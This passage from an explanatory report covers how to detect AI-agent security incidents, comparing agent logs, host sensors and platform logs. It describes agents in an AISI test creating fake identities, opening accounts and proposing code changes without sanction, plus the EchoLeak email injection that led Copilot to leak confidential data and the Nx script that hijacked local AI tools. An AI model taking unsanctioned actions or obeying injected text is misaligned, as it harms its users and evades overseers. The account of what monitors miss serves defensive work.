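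| Control-plane log | Delivery of the email | A new public repository in the developer's account | New accounts and a proposed code change, in GitHub's log only |

The agent log is the best record of AISI's run. It would contain the plan, the fake identities and the reasoning that connected them, whereas GitHub could see only a new user proposing a change. An agent log would also be the best record of an EchoLeak attack, if it kept the text of retrieved emails. A log with only the employee's question and Copilot's reply would show confidential details in a strange web address, but not that an outsider had asked for them.

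In the Nx case, even a complete agent log could mislead an analyst. The malicious script started the AI tool and gave it a request, so the request would appear in the log as the user's own, and there was no planted document to find. A host sensor could clear this up by showing that a package installer had started the tool while the developer was doing something else.

The agent log also shows little of the Nx attack. The script did the searching and uploading itself, and it stole credentials even from machines without any AI tools. If a coding agent had installed the package, its log would contain an ordinary installation command and perhaps some harmless-looking output. Attackers had stolen the publishing credential earlier, in another organisation's build system, so a company that uses the package could not have a record of that theft.

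### Detection when every channel is permitted

These attacks used familiar destinations, as did the command traffic at Hugging Face, so a monitor has to look at what the agent or script does there. Coding agents routinely read public projects, but they open accounts or email strangers rarely enough that these actions can require approval. The same applies to creating a public repository at a company that normally keeps its code private. For a mail assistant, the warning sign is an answer that combines an outsider's text, internal data and an address outside the company.

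Searching old agent logs is also harder when agents are allowed to use the internet. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which agents were supposed to be offline but had internet access by mistake. It filtered its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In AISI's test, agents were allowed to use the internet, so the same filter would have flagged many harmless runs. AISI has still scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews.

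The base rate was at least favourable in AISI's test, where 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. Suppose a monitor had caught nine of those runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 112:

112 × 0.05 ≈ 6 false alarms

Staff would have had to check about 15 runs, and nine of the alerts would have been correct. In everyday work, attacks are far rarer, so a company would do better to require approval for the few kinds of posting and sharing that its agents rarely need.
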